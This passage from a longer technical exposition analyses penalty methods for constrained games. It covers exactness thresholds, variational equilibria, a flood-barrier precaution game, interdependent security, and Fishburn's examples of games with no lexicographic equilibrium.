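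The other way is to find a sufficient weight in advance, using the bound Lip/γ from the case of one decision-maker. Lip is the steepness of utility, and γ is the least excess per unit of distance from a permitted reply. If each player's Lip and γ hold for all strategies of the rivals, and every player always has a permitted reply, the penalised and constrained games have the same equilibria at any weight above the largest Lip/γ. For the operators, this bound is 3/0.1 = 30, which is the true threshold. For a warehouse, γ is 0.1 times the amount its neighbour stores. That amount can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no positive γ holds for all the neighbour's strategies, and the bound gives no finite weight.

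### A limit that the players share

The players may also share a single limit, such as a cap on total emissions. Ba and Pang's Example 2 adds a penalty to a two-player game from Facchinei and Kanzow's survey, in which each player chooses a number and the two numbers may not sum to more than 1. (Ba and Pang misprint the 1 as 0.) The players' utilities are −(x_1 − 1)² and −(x_2 − 1/2)², and the constrained equilibria are the pairs (α, 1 − α) with α between 1/2 and 1. The penalised game subtracts M · max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1) from each player's utility.

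Suppose the sum exceeds 1. The first player then raises x_1 until the marginal utility, 2(1 − x_1), equals M, which gives x_1 = 1 − M/2. Similarly, the second player chooses x_2 = 1/2 − M/2. The sum is then 3/2 − M, which exceeds 1 only if M is below 1/2. At larger weights, every equilibrium lies on the limit.

At a point (α, 1 − α) on the limit, the first player would gain 2(1 − α) per unit by exceeding the limit slightly, and the second would gain 2α − 1. These gains are the players' multipliers. Neither player deviates if M is at least as large as both, so the point is an equilibrium when α lies between 1 − M/2 and 1/2 + M/2 and also between 1/2 and 1.

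| Weight M | Equilibria of the penalised game | Sum of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.875, 0.375) | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | (0.75, 0.25) | 1 |
| 0.8 | all points from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1) | 1 |
| 1 or more | all points from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) | 1 |

The penalty is therefore exact from M = 1. Requiring both numbers to lie between 0 and 1 changes none of these equilibria. With that restriction, Lip is 2 for the first player and 1 for the second, and γ is 1 for both, so Proposition 3 gives a cruder bound of 2.

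When the penalty weight is between 1/2 and 1, every penalised equilibrium is a constrained equilibrium, but some constrained equilibria are not recovered. A regulator who only wants a safe outcome can set the weight to 1/2. Raising it further doesn't improve safety, and it makes the outcome harder to predict because it adds equilibria in which one player bears most of the burden. By contrast, an oversized hinge penalty was harmless for a single decision-maker.

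### Variational equilibria

The equilibrium at M = 1/2 is special because the multipliers of the two players are equal there. Setting 2(1 − α) equal to 2α − 1 gives α = 3/4 and a multiplier of 1/2. A constrained equilibrium in which all players have the same multiplier for a shared limit is a variational equilibrium. The name comes from an equivalent definition, a variational inequality. If X is the set of permitted profiles and is convex, a profile x in X is a variational equilibrium when

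Σ_i ∇_i u_i(x) · (y_i − x_i) ≤ 0 for every y in X,

where ∇_i u_i is player i's marginal utility with respect to x_i. At (3/4, 1/4), both marginal utilities are 1/2, so the sum is (y_1 + y_2 − 1)/2, which is never positive within the limit.

An ordinary constrained equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one player at a time, whereas the inequality covers permitted changes by several players together. Facchinei and Kanzow therefore describe variational equilibria as more socially stable. In *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad (2026) interpret them economically, as equilibria where everyone faces the same price for a shared resource. In the example, where each player's utility depends only on their own number, the variational equilibrium also maximises the sum of utilities. Ba and Pang are less convinced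 that variational equilibria deserve special attention, and think their main advantage is that they are easier to compute.

One reason to doubt the variational equilibrium is that it depends on the units of utility. Doubling the second player's utility doesn't change that player's preferences, so the constrained equilibria stay the same. But the second multiplier becomes 4α − 2, and the variational equilibrium moves to (2/3, 1/3), as Facchinei and Kanzow point out. If utility means money, a common multiplier is natural. If utility represents preferences among gambles, its scale is arbitrary, and so is the comparison between players. Rosen's original concept, the normalised equilibrium, handles this by allowing any positive scale factor for each player.

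A smooth penalty selects the variational equilibrium. Tatarenko and colleagues consider games in which all players pay the same smooth penalty, such as M/2 times the square of the shared excess. They assume strong monotonicity, which roughly means that each player's marginal utility falls steadily as their own strategy increases, and that this effect outweighs the players' influence on one another. They prove that the penalised game has a single equilibrium at each weight M, and that this equilibrium converges to the unique variational equilibrium as M grows. If the excess is also at least proportional to the distance from the permitted set, the violation shrinks at least as fast as 1/M and the distance from the variational equilibrium at least as fast as 1/√M.

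In Ba and Pang's game, this squared penalty leaves an excess of 1/(2(M + 1)). At M = 9 the players choose (0.775, 0.275), and at M = 99 they choose (0.7525, 0.2525). The sum stays above 1, but as M grows the players approach (3/4, 1/4) and no other point. If the excess is e, a further unit adds to the penalty at the rate M · e, whichever player adds it. Under a hinge penalty, going a unit over the limit adds M to the penalty, but cutting back a unit from the limit doesn't reduce it, so players with different multipliers can all be content to stay at the limit. The designer must therefore choose between meeting the limit exactly and knowing which equilibrium to expect.

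Unequal weights select other equilibria. Under the squared penalty, if the first player's weight is twice the second's, the equilibria converge to the point where the first multiplier is twice the second, (2/3, 1/3). Bongarti and Hintermüller also propose using unequal multipliers to select an equilibrium, and they call this "multiplier bias".

### When a player depends on the others to meet the limit

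Ba and Pang's Proposition 3 requires that everyone always has a permitted reply. They consider this requirement one of its main weaknesses, because even simple games with shared limits can violate it. Suppose the regulator holds each operator responsible for both plants, so that both limits apply to both operators and each pays M times the sum of the two excesses. If one operator chooses 1, the risk at that operator's plant is at least 0.1, and the other operator has no reply that brings it within the limit.

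The paper's Theorem 5 weakens this requirement. At every forbidden profile, at least one player must be able to reduce the penalty at some minimum rate α by changing strategy alone. If Lip bounds the steepness of every player's utility, that player gains by doing so at any weight above Lip/α, so no forbidden profile is an equilibrium. With shared responsibility, the operator of a plant that exceeds its limit can always reduce the excess by at least 0.1 per unit, so every weight above 3/0.1 = 30 leads to a safe outcome.

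Theorem 5 guarantees only that every penalised equilibrium is a constrained one, and here the converse requires a much larger penalty weight M. Shared responsibility creates new constrained equilibria, such as (0.5, 0), where the first plant is at its limit and the second operator can't cut any corners without pushing that plant over. Each unit of corner-cutting earns the second operator 3 and adds only 0.02 to the first plant's risk, so the penalty deters it only if M is at least 3/0.02 = 150. When M is between 30 and 150, the only penalised equilibrium is (5/12, 5/12), where the multiplier of each limit is 25 for both operators. Once M reaches 150, there is a continuous range of equilibria. In the most unequal of these, one operator earns 1.5 and the other earns nothing.

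Facchinei and Pang had earlier proved a converse result in *Exact penalty functions for generalized Nash problems*. If a single number bounds the players' multipliers at all constrained equilibria, then every constrained equilibrium is a penalised equilibrium at any weight above that number. To show that a penalised equilibrium is a constrained one, they have to assume that it meets the limits. They doubt that this assumption can be dropped in general, because a game contains a separate problem for each combination of the rivals' strategies, and some of those problems may have no permitted reply.

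For shared limits that are convex in the whole profile, a natural condition rules out unsafe equilibria. Facchinei and Kanzow analyse a procedure that doubles the penalty weights whenever they seem too small. They prove that the doubling stops after finitely many steps if the procedure's profiles stay bounded and either the limits are linear or some profile is strictly within all of them (Slater's condition). Ba and Pang prove a similar result for closed, bounded and convex strategy sets.

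One such profile can be enough because the penalty falls when all players move straight from a forbidden profile towards the profile with slack. If the penalty is smooth at forbidden profiles, the rate at which it falls is the sum of the effects of the individual players' moves, so at least one player's move must reduce it. This is why both papers combine several excesses with a measure such as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smooth wherever a limit is broken. Simply adding the excesses creates kinks where no player may be able to reduce the penalty alone, even though a joint move would reduce it. Ba and Pang give an example where this leaves an unsafe equilibrium at every large weight.

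Even when Slater's condition holds, some constrained equilibria may not be penalised equilibria at any finite weight. Facchinei and Kanzow consider the limit x_1² + x_2² ≤ 1, which the profile (0, 0) satisfies with slack. Suppose each player chooses a number between 0 and 1 and has a utility equal to that number. Every point on the quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is then a constrained equilibrium. Under a hinge penalty with M above 1/√2, or about 0.71, the penalised equilibria are the points (x_1, x_2) on this quarter circle for which M is at least both 1/(2x_1) and 1/(2x_2). With a weight of 1, these are the points where both numbers are at least 0.5, and with a weight of 10, those where both are at least 0.05. The point (1, 0) is not a penalised equilibrium at any finite weight, because the second player can gain x_2 by choosing a small x_2 while incurring a penalty of only Mx_2².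 The multipliers grow without bound towards the ends of the quarter circle, so Facchinei and Pang's assumption fails.

A stricter condition, the extended Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification, excludes such points. At a given profile, it requires each player to have a direction of movement that reduces all of that player's losses that are at or above their limits. The second player has no such direction at (1, 0), because the slope of x_2² is zero there. Facchinei and Kanzow prove that the weights in their procedure stay finite if the condition holds at every profile where the procedure can settle, even if the players have different limits. The condition can also fail in cases that the result for linear limits still covers. For example, if a shared set of limits includes x_3 ≤ 0, a player who controls only x_1 can't reduce an excess in x_3. The result still applies because the player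 who controls x_3 can reduce it.

Checking the corresponding condition for the players as a group isn't enough. Kanzow and Steck (2018), in *Augmented Lagrangian Methods for the Solution of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, give two examples in which two players each choose one number. In one, the first player must keep x_1 at or below 0, and the second must keep x_1 + x_2² at or below 0. At (0, 0), a central planner can reduce both losses by lowering x_1, so the group meets the condition. The second player fails it because they control only x_2 and can't reduce either loss by changing it.

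In the other example, the players must keep 2x_1 − x_2² and 2x_2 − x_1² at or below 1. At (1, 1), each can reduce the loss on their own limit by lowering their own number, so both pass the player-by-player condition. The group fails, because near (1, 1) lowering x_1 raises the second player's loss as fast as it reduces the first player's, and likewise for x_2. Kanzow and Steck prove that if the player-by-player condition holds at the limit of a sequence of profiles that come ever closer to satisfying each player's first-order conditions, the multipliers along the sequence stay bounded, whether or not the group passes.

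## Unsafe equilibria that no penalty removes

A penalty deters a player from an unsafe strategy only if another strategy would lower that player's penalty. If no player can lower their penalty alone, the players can stay at an unsafe equilibrium no matter how large the weight M is. The safe-reply condition from the previous section rules this out, but it doesn't hold when several players must cooperate to reach safety.

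### The precaution game

Two companies each own half of a flood barrier. Maintaining a half costs its owner 1, and a flood is certain unless both maintain their halves. The failure loss L is the probability of a flood, and each company bears the full penalty M · L.

If both companies maintain their halves, each scores −1. If neither does, each scores −M. If only one does, it scores −1 − M and the other scores −M. Both maintaining is an equilibrium when M is at least 1, because a company that stopped would gain 1 and lose M. Neither maintaining is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of M. A company that maintained its half alone would lose 1 and the flood would still come, so it would incur the penalty either way and the size of M doesn't affect its decision.

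When M is above 1, there is a third equilibrium in which both companies randomise. If the neighbour maintains with probability p, maintenance costs a company 1 and lowers its expected penalty by Mp, so the company is indifferent when p = 1/M. In this equilibrium each company maintains with probability 1/M, so a flood has probability 1 − 1/M², which is 75% at M = 2, 99% at M = 10 and 99.99% at M = 100. The flood risk rises with M because a larger penalty makes a company indifferent at a lower probability that its neighbour maintains.

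| Equilibrium | Probability of a flood | Weights at which it exists | Lexicographic equilibrium | Constrained equilibrium with a limit of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maintain | 0 | M ≥ 1 | yes | yes |
| Each maintains with probability 1/M | 1 − 1/M² | M > 1 | no | no |
| Neither maintains | 1 | all | yes | no |

The outcome where neither company maintains its half is a lexicographic equilibrium. If one company neglects its half, the other has a failure loss of 1 whether or not it maintains, so under strict priority it chooses the cheaper option. The flood is therefore consistent with strict priority, and we shouldn't expect a larger M to prevent it. The mixed equilibrium is not lexicographic, because if the neighbour maintains with any positive probability, maintaining lowers the risk, and strict priority then requires a company to maintain with probability 1. As M grows, the mixed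 equilibrium approaches the one where neither maintains.

The unsafe equilibrium also remains under a hinge penalty when the limit is above zero. With a limit of 0.19, the constrained equilibria are the pairs of maintenance probabilities whose product is 0.81, such as (0.9, 0.9). But if a company's neighbour never maintains, the failure loss is 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.81 whatever the company does, so the company can't reduce the penalty by maintaining.

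*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies a milder version of the problem, in which airlines decide whether to screen baggage for bombs. In its two-airline example, an airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of disaster from its own bags. An airline whose partner doesn't screen has a 20% chance of disaster from a transferred bag, whether or not it screens its own. A disaster causes a loss of M, and a second one adds nothing to it. Screening is therefore worth 0.1M if the partner screens, but only 0.08M if the partner doesn't, because a fifth of the time a transferred bag would have caused the disaster anyway. At M = 1000, these values are 100 and 80. Screening costs 95, so it is an equilibrium for both airlines to screen and also for neither to screen.

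Here a large enough penalty does remove the bad equilibrium, because once M exceeds 95/0.08 = 1187.5, screening is the better choice whatever the partner does. If the chance of a disaster from the partner's bags is 99% instead of 20%, the threshold is 95,000, and if it is 100%, no finite M is enough. The precaution game is an extreme case of this model, in which either company's neglect makes disaster certain. Having more airlines can make the problem easier, because in Kunreuther and Heal's model a dangerous bag moves to only one other airline. With ten airlines, even if every dangerous bag moves on, nine partners that don't screen cause a disaster at the tenth with a probability of about 65%, and any M above about 2742 makes screening worthwhile.

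### Three shared limits

The same failure can occur when every limit is linear and safe profiles are plentiful. In Ba and Pang's Example 4, two players choose numbers x_1 and x_2 between 0 and 4, and each player's utility is their own number. They share three limits:

x_1 + x_2 ≤ 2, 2x_1 − x_2 ≤ 2 and 2x_2 − x_1 ≤ 2.

The constrained equilibria are the points on the line x_1 + x_2 = 2 between (4/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 4/3).

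Suppose each player's penalty is M times the sum of the three excesses. At (2, 2), the players exceed the first limit by 2 and meet the other two exactly. If the first player lowers x_1 by t, the excess over the first limit falls by t, but 2x_2 − x_1 rises by t and exceeds the third limit by that amount. The sum stays at 2, so the player loses t in utility without reducing the penalty. Raising x_1 by t adds t to the player's utility but 3Mt to the penalty. The second player is in the same position, so (2, 2) is an equilibrium for every M ≥ 1/3.

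Both players would be far better off at (1, 1), which meets all three limits. At M = 1000, each scores 1 there and −1998 at (2, 2). If both lowered their numbers by t, the sum would fall by 2t without creating a new excess.

The problem disappears if the penalty uses the Euclidean norm of the excesses, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the first player lowers x_1 from 2 to 2 − t, the norm goes from 2 to √((2 − t)² + t²). It falls at an initial rate of 1, because a new excess close to zero adds almost nothing to the sum of squares. Any M above 1 therefore makes the move worthwhile.

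| Measure of violation | Value at (2, 2) | Value at (1.5, 2) | Penalised equilibria for M above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the excesses | 2 | 2 | the constrained equilibria and (2, 2) |
| Euclidean norm | 2 | 1.58 | the constrained equilibria |
| Squared Euclidean norm | 4 | 2.5 | points where x_1 + x_2 = 2 + 1/(2M) and the other limits hold |

The squared norm also removes (2, 2), but it is only asymptotic. At M = 50, the players' numbers add up to 2.01. The choice between the sum and the Euclidean norm affected only the weight needed for a single decision-maker, but with several players it can determine whether any weight works.

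### The strong descent condition

Let r(x) be the measure of violation at profile x, which is zero exactly when x meets every limit. Let r′(x; d) be the rate at which r changes as the players start to move from x in the direction d. Ba and Pang's strong descent condition requires a number α > 0 such that, at every forbidden profile, some available direction d satisfies

r′(x; d) ≤ −α‖d‖,

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. In other words, there is always a way to reduce the violation at a rate of at least α per unit of distance.

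For a single decision-maker, any such direction is enough. In a game, a player can't carry out a joint move alone, so Theorem 5 also requires one of two conditions. Either the direction changes only one player's strategy, or the effects of the players' separate moves add up to a reduction at least as large as that of the joint move. In the second case, with N players, at least one player can reduce the violation alone at a rate of at least α/√N. The threshold for M is then the steepness of utility divided by the rate that a single player can achieve, as in the previous section.

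In Example 4 with summed excesses, the joint direction (−1, −1) reduces the violation at (2, 2) at a rate of 2, but each player's part of that move, taken alone, reduces it at a rate of 0. The separate effects add up to 0, so the theorem doesn't apply. With the Euclidean norm, each player's part reduces the violation at a rate of 1, for a total equal to the joint rate of 2. The separate effects always add up to the joint rate when the measure is smooth at forbidden profiles, as explained in the previous section.

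The precaution game violates the condition even for joint moves. If the companies maintain their halves with probabilities p_1 and p_2, the probability of a flood is

r = 1 − p_1p_2.

The first company can reduce r at rate p_2, and the second at rate p_1. Both rates are zero when neither company maintains. Raising both probabilities from 0 to t lowers r by only t², so the initial rate of the joint change is also zero. This measure is smooth everywhere, so smoothness alone is not enough.

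In the mixed equilibrium, each company can reduce the risk only at a rate of 1/M. Since the penalty has weight M, maintenance saves exactly 1, which equals its cost. As M grows, the unsafe equilibrium moves to profiles where each player has less and less influence on the risk, as in the earlier example of two warehouses.

### Testing an unsafe profile

A designer can test an unsafe profile by holding the other players' strategies fixed and checking how much each player could lower their own measure of violation. If some player could lower it by g, the profile is not an equilibrium at any penalty weight M above Δu/g, where Δu is that player's utility range, because the reduction in penalty would exceed any possible loss of utility. If no player can lower it, raising M gives nobody a reason to deviate, but the profile may still not be an equilibrium. A player may have a better strategy with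 the same violation, or the measure may be so flat near its minimum, as a squared one can be, that at every weight some small extra violation gains more utility than it adds in penalty. The profile is an equilibrium at every large enough weight if no player has a better strategy with the same violation, utility changes at a bounded rate, and every other move raises the mover's violation at least in proportion to the size of the move.

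For (2, 2) in Example 4, g is 0 when the penalty uses the sum of the excesses. When it uses their Euclidean norm, the first player can lower the norm from 2 to √2 by choosing x_1 = 1, so g is about 0.59. Since Δu is 4, any weight above about 6.8 is guaranteed to remove (2, 2), although the true threshold is 1.

Even if every unsafe profile passes this test, a single finite weight may not remove them all. At the mixed equilibrium of the precaution game, a company could lower the probability of a flood by (1 − 1/M)/M, which is positive at every M but is only 0.0099 at M = 100. To find a common weight, a designer also has to check the strong descent condition, which requires that the reduction per unit of distance doesn't shrink towards zero.

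To find the dangerous profiles, it helps to study a simpler game in which players ignore utility and only minimise their own violation. In *Equilibrium and Infeasibility*, Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi (2026) consider games with continuous utilities and measures of violation, where each player chooses a number from a closed and bounded interval. They prove that at any profile that penalised equilibria approach as M goes to infinity, safe or unsafe, each player's violation is as small as that player alone can make it. Any such profile is therefore an equilibrium of the simpler game, so if all of that game's equilibria are safe, penalised equilibria can't approach an unsafe profile. For the precaution game, the simpler game has two equilibria, one where both companies maintain and one where neither does.

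Kanzow and Steck call a version of this simpler game with squared violations the Feasibility GNEP (generalised Nash equilibrium problem). They prove that all its solutions are safe if the players share limits that are convex in the whole profile, any private limits are convex too, and at least one profile meets every limit. Example 4 satisfies these conditions, but the precaution game doesn't, because 1 − p_1p_2 is not convex in the two probabilities together.

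Algorithms can converge to unsafe solutions. Kanzow and Steck tested a method that combines a squared penalty with estimates of the multipliers. On one standard test problem, with suitable settings, it converged to the forbidden point (1.5, 0, 2). They confirmed that this point solves the Feasibility GNEP, so no player could have reduced their own violation there.

### Changing the measure or the strategies

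In Example 4, replacing the sum with the Euclidean norm assumes little, since a regulator who can calculate one can calculate the other. In the precaution game, no formula based only on the probability of a flood will work, because that probability is 1 whenever the neighbour neglects its half. The penalty has to depend on the precautions themselves. One such measure is the distance from the safe profile,

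√((1 − p_1)² + (1 − p_2)²).

At every unsafe profile, the company that maintains less often can reduce this distance at a rate of at least 1/√2, so any M above √2 leaves only the safe equilibrium. Charging each company M times its own probability of neglect works for any M above 1. But both penalties work only if inspectors can check maintenance before a flood and the regulator knows which precautions matter.

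Ba and Pang also show that the summed penalty becomes exact in Example 4 if each player may choose only numbers that occur in some permitted profile. This restricts both players to the range from 0 to 4/3 and so excludes (2, 2). At the new corner, (4/3, 4/3), the players exceed only the first limit, and either of them can remove that excess alone. To set the restriction, the designer has to work out which profiles are safe. Ba and Pang leave extending the restriction to other games for future work.

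The same restriction in the precaution game would make maintenance compulsory and the penalty unnecessary. A weaker rule is enough, such as random inspections that force each company to maintain its half at least 1% of the time. Each company can then always reduce the probability of a flood at a rate of at least 0.01, so by Theorem 5 any M above 1/0.01 = 100 leaves only the safe equilibrium.

### Deciding together

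Another remedy is to let the players change their strategies jointly. Ba and Pang show that even the summed penalty is exact in Example 4 if it enters the variational inequality for the whole game instead of each player's separate problem. In this example, that is equivalent to a single planner maximising x_1 + x_2 minus one penalty. The planner's objective is 4 − 2M at (2, 2) and 2 at any constrained equilibrium, so (2, 2) is worse for every M above 1. This remedy works if someone controls both players, or if they are learners trained together on a common objective (see the section on computing equilibria).

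Independent players would need a binding agreement. In *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*, Braouezec and Kiani (2022) consider players who start with separate limits and agree to choose only replies that satisfy every player's limits. They prove that every constrained equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium under the agreement, and that the agreement can create new ones.

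A variation on an example from Reulke and colleagues shows why an agreement can be useful. Two players claim shares of a resource of size 1, and each wants as much as possible. Both need at least 0.3, but the first player's limits require only 0.1 to stay unused, while the second player's require 0.2. There is no constrained equilibrium, because the first player always claims enough to leave only 0.1. As M grows, the penalised equilibria approach (0.6, 0.3), where the second player breaks a limit and can't fix it, while the first player could fix it but isn't penalised. If both agree to respect all the limits, every division of 0.8 that gives each player at least 0.3 is an equilibrium.

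Braouezec and Kiani consider agreements that players negotiate before the game, and they acknowledge that long negotiations can be costly and that commitment is a problem. In the precaution game, however, only one company has to commit. If its neighbour can see that the company is bound to maintain its half, the neighbour gets −1 by maintaining the other half and −M by neglecting it, so it maintains that half at any M above 1.

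Larger groups may need more commitments. Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security* (2004), a later and more general paper of the same name, characterises the smallest coalition whose change of strategy can tip everyone else from a bad equilibrium to a good one, and shows that it is also the cheapest such coalition. If ten companies each owned a section of the flood barrier and a flood were certain unless all ten maintained their sections, nine would have to commit before the tenth had a reason to follow, because with only eight committed, the last two would be playing the precaution game.

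### Selecting the safe equilibrium

A coordinator can also tell the players which equilibrium to expect, without changing the penalty or the strategies. In a correlated equilibrium, a coordinator draws a strategy profile at random and privately recommends to each player their part of it, and no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (2026) uses a linear programme to find the correlated equilibrium with the lowest cost to the whole system. In its example, two drivers meet at an intersection. If both go, each incurs a cost of 5, and if both stop, each incurs a cost of 1. If only one goes, that driver incurs a cost of −1 and the other a cost of 1. When a coordinator flips a fair coin to decide which driver to tell to go and which to tell to stop, neither gains by disobeying, and they avoid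 a crash.

In the precaution game, the coordinator would recommend that both companies maintain their halves. They would obey at any M of at least 1 if each trusts the other to obey. But a recommendation that neither maintain its half would be equally self-enforcing, so the result depends on the coordinator's goal as well as the companies' trust.

A large penalty can make it easier to reach the safe equilibrium without a coordinator. A company expects to gain from maintenance if it believes its neighbour will maintain with probability above 1/M. This threshold is 50% at M = 2 but only 1% at M = 100. It is also the probability that each company maintains in the mixed equilibrium, which is why that equilibrium is so dangerous when M is large.

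Research on the minimum-effort game suggests that such differences in incentives matter. In this game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, and each player pays for their own effort. Over a range of costs, every common level of effort is an equilibrium, so the equilibria alone give no reason to expect effort to change with its cost. Yet *Comparative Statics of the Minimum-Effort Coordination Game* (Myung and Romero, 2013) found that effort falls as its cost rises. Raising M in the precaution game makes maintenance cheaper relative to a flood, so by analogy it should make the safe equilibrium more likely. But a company that is certain its neighbour won't do maintenance has no reason to do any itself, however large M is.

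## Limits that are not lexicographic equilibria

A large linear penalty leads a single decision-maker to the lexicographic optimum. With several players, the penalised equilibria can approach a profile that isn't a lexicographic equilibrium, even with two players and two strategies each. In a finite game, this happens only when players randomise.

### Pure strategies

In a game with finitely many pure strategies, let Δu_i be player i's utility range, and let the loss gap δ_i now be the smallest positive change in failure loss that player i can cause by switching between two pure strategies while the others keep theirs. If M is greater than Δu_i/δ_i for every player, the penalised game and the lexicographic game have the same pure-strategy equilibria.

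To prove this, fix the other players' pure strategies. Player i then has finitely many strategies to choose from, so the argument for a single decision-maker with finitely many choices applies, and player i ranks these strategies in the same order in both games.

Mixed deviations don't change this. In the penalised game, a mixed strategy can't do better than the best pure strategy in it. In the lexicographic game, a mixed strategy reaches the lowest available loss only if every pure strategy in it does, and its utility is then the average of theirs. A pure profile is therefore an equilibrium of one game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the other.

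In the precaution game, where two companies each maintain half of a flood barrier, the threshold is 1. Above it, the two pure penalised equilibria are lexicographic equilibria, but the mixed one isn't.

The proof fails for mixed strategies because the loss gap disappears. If a company's neighbour maintains its half with probability q, the company can lower the probability of a flood by q, and q can be as small as we like. A weight that is large enough at q = 0.01 may be too small at q = 0.001. In the precaution game, this only adds an unwanted equilibrium. In other games, all penalised equilibria are mixed, and there is no lexicographic equilibrium for them to approach.

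### An attacker and a defender

Fishburn (1971), in *On the Foundations of Game Theory*, gave a simple example that can be read as a contest between a bank and an attacker. Each morning the bank decides whether to open its payment system, and at the same time the attacker decides whether to attack. An attack on an open system is a failure. If the bank closes and no attack comes, it loses a day's business, worth 1. If it closes and is attacked, its insurer covers the loss.

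| | Bank opens | Bank closes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker attacks | failure | no loss |
| Attacker stays away | no loss | ordinary loss of 1 |

Let a be the probability of an attack and p the probability that the bank opens. The probability of failure is ap, and the expected ordinary loss is (1 − a)(1 − p). The bank aims first to minimise the probability of failure and second to minimise the expected ordinary loss. The attacker aims to maximise them, in the same order of priority.

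This game has no lexicographic equilibrium. If a is positive, the bank must choose p = 0, because opening at all risks failure. But if p = 0, the attacker can't cause a failure and prefers a = 0, which maximises the ordinary loss. If a = 0, the bank can open without risk and chooses p = 1, but the attacker then prefers a = 1.

The penalised game does have an equilibrium. The bank minimises

M · ap + (1 − a)(1 − p),

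and the attacker maximises it. The bank is indifferent between opening and closing when Ma = 1 − a, and the attacker is indifferent between attacking and staying away when Mp = 1 − p. The only equilibrium is therefore

a = p = 1/(M + 1).

The probability of failure is 1/(M + 1)², and the bank's total penalised loss, which is the value of the game, is M/(M + 1).

| Weight M | Probability of an attack, and of opening | Probability of failure | Ordinary loss | Value |
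|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.99 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

As M grows, the equilibrium approaches a = p = 0, where the bank never opens and the attacker never attacks. The attacker has no reason to deviate, but the bank does, because it could open every day and earn the business it now loses without any risk of failure.

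This happens because the weight needed to keep the bank closed has no upper bound. At attack probability a, opening instead of closing saves 1 − a and adds a to the probability of failure, so the bank stays closed only if M is at least (1 − a)/a, which is 99 at a = 0.01 and 9999 at a = 0.0001. A larger M makes the bank more cautious, but the attacker responds by attacking less often. At a = 1/(M + 1) the required weight is exactly M, so the bank is indifferent at every finite weight. At a = 0 both choices are equally safe, so the set of safest replies suddenly grows. Lower hemicontinuity rules out this kind of jump in the convergence proof for constrained equilibria.

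### Guarantees without an equilibrium

In ordinary two-player zero-sum games, each player can find an equilibrium strategy by considering only the worst case. A maximin strategy gives the attacker the best possible guarantee, and a minimax strategy does the same for the defender. The two guarantees match by von Neumann's minimax theorem, so the strategies form an equilibrium.

Fishburn proves that part of this still holds under lexicographic preferences. If an equilibrium exists, its strategies are maximin and minimax. If there are several equilibria, they are equally good, and each player can use a strategy from any of them. But an equilibrium may not exist, and the guarantees may not exist either.

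The bank's minimax strategy is to stay closed, which rules out failure and limits the ordinary loss to 1. The attacker has no maximin strategy. Any positive a forces a cautious bank to close, which guarantees the attacker an ordinary loss of 1 − a. The attacker therefore wants a as small as possible, but at a = 0 the bank can open safely and the guarantee drops to zero. Fishburn also constructs a game in which neither player has a best guarantee, by giving the defender a third strategy and both players a third priority.

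Even when both players have one, the guarantees may not match. Suppose a guard can protect only one of two gates, and an intruder attacks one of them. A failure occurs if the intruder attacks the unprotected gate. An attack on the north gate also causes ordinary damage of 1, whether or not the gate is protected. If the intruder attacks the north gate with probability a and the guard leaves it unprotected with probability p, the probability of failure is ap + (1 − a)(1 − p) and the expected ordinary damage is a. Another of Fishburn's examples has these payoffs.

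Both players get their best guarantee by choosing each gate half the time, which makes the probability of failure 1/2. The intruder can then be sure of ordinary damage of 1/2, but the guard can only be sure that it is at most 1. The half-and-half profile isn't an equilibrium, because the intruder could double the ordinary damage, with the same probability of failure, by attacking the north gate every time.

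With a linear penalty, the intruder still attacks each gate half the time, but the guard leaves the north gate unprotected with probability 1/2 − 1/(2M), which is 49.5% at M = 100. The extra protection lowers the intruder's chance of success at the north gate just enough to offset the ordinary damage there. As M grows, the extra protection shrinks to zero, and in the limit the intruder has no reason not to attack the north gate every time.

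Fishburn was correcting a widespread belief. In 1954 Robert Thrall ended an account of Hausner's theorem on lexicographic utility by calling such utilities "perfectly satisfactory for game theory", and several later works, including Luce and Raiffa's textbook, repeated the view. Fishburn admits he had believed it too. His correction was easy to miss. Half a century later, Bürgin, Epperlein and Wirth (2021) suspected in *Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences* that it was folk knowledge that lexicographic equilibria may not exist, but they could not find a published example, so they gave their own.

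Games with no lexicographic equilibrium are common. A lexicographic equilibrium must also be an equilibrium of the game in failure loss alone, since otherwise some player could improve on the first priority. If that equilibrium is mixed, all the strategies a player mixes have the same failure loss, so the player chooses among them by the second priority. Unless they tie on that too, the player does better by dropping the worse ones, and the mixture is not a lexicographic equilibrium. Ties on both priorities are unlikely when the payoffs are arbitrary numbers. *Distribution-Valued Games* studies games whose payoffs are probability distributions over finitely many outcomes, which the players compare lexicographically, and proves that almost all such games have an equilibrium only if they have a pure one. A designer who finds a pure lexicographic equilibrium can use the threshold Δu_i/δ_i to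 preserve it.

### What the limit does satisfy

The limit of the penalised equilibria always meets the first priority. In a penalised equilibrium, each player's failure loss is within Δu_i/M of the lowest that the player could reach alone, for the same reason that a player's excess over a limit is at most Δu/M. If losses are continuous, as they are in finite games with mixed strategies, the limit is therefore an equilibrium of the game in failure loss alone, just as Reulke and colleagues found for violations of a limit. (For an attacker who wants failures, L_i is minus the probability of failure.)

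This leaves the second priority. The bank's game in failure loss alone has many equilibria, because any attack probability is an equilibrium strategy while the bank stays closed. The penalised equilibria approach the one with a = 0. H. D. Mills's 1956 theorem helps explain this limit for zero-sum games.

Mills asked how the value of a game changes when its payoffs change slightly. Attia, Oliu-Barton and Saona (2024) state the answer in *Marginal Values of a Stochastic Game*. Let A be the table of first-priority payoffs and B the table of second-priority payoffs. If the payoffs change from A to A + εB, the value initially changes at a rate equal to the value of game B with both players restricted to strategies that are optimal in A. Gross (1954) had already shown in *The derivatives of the value of a game* that optimal strategies determine this rate when only one payoff changes.

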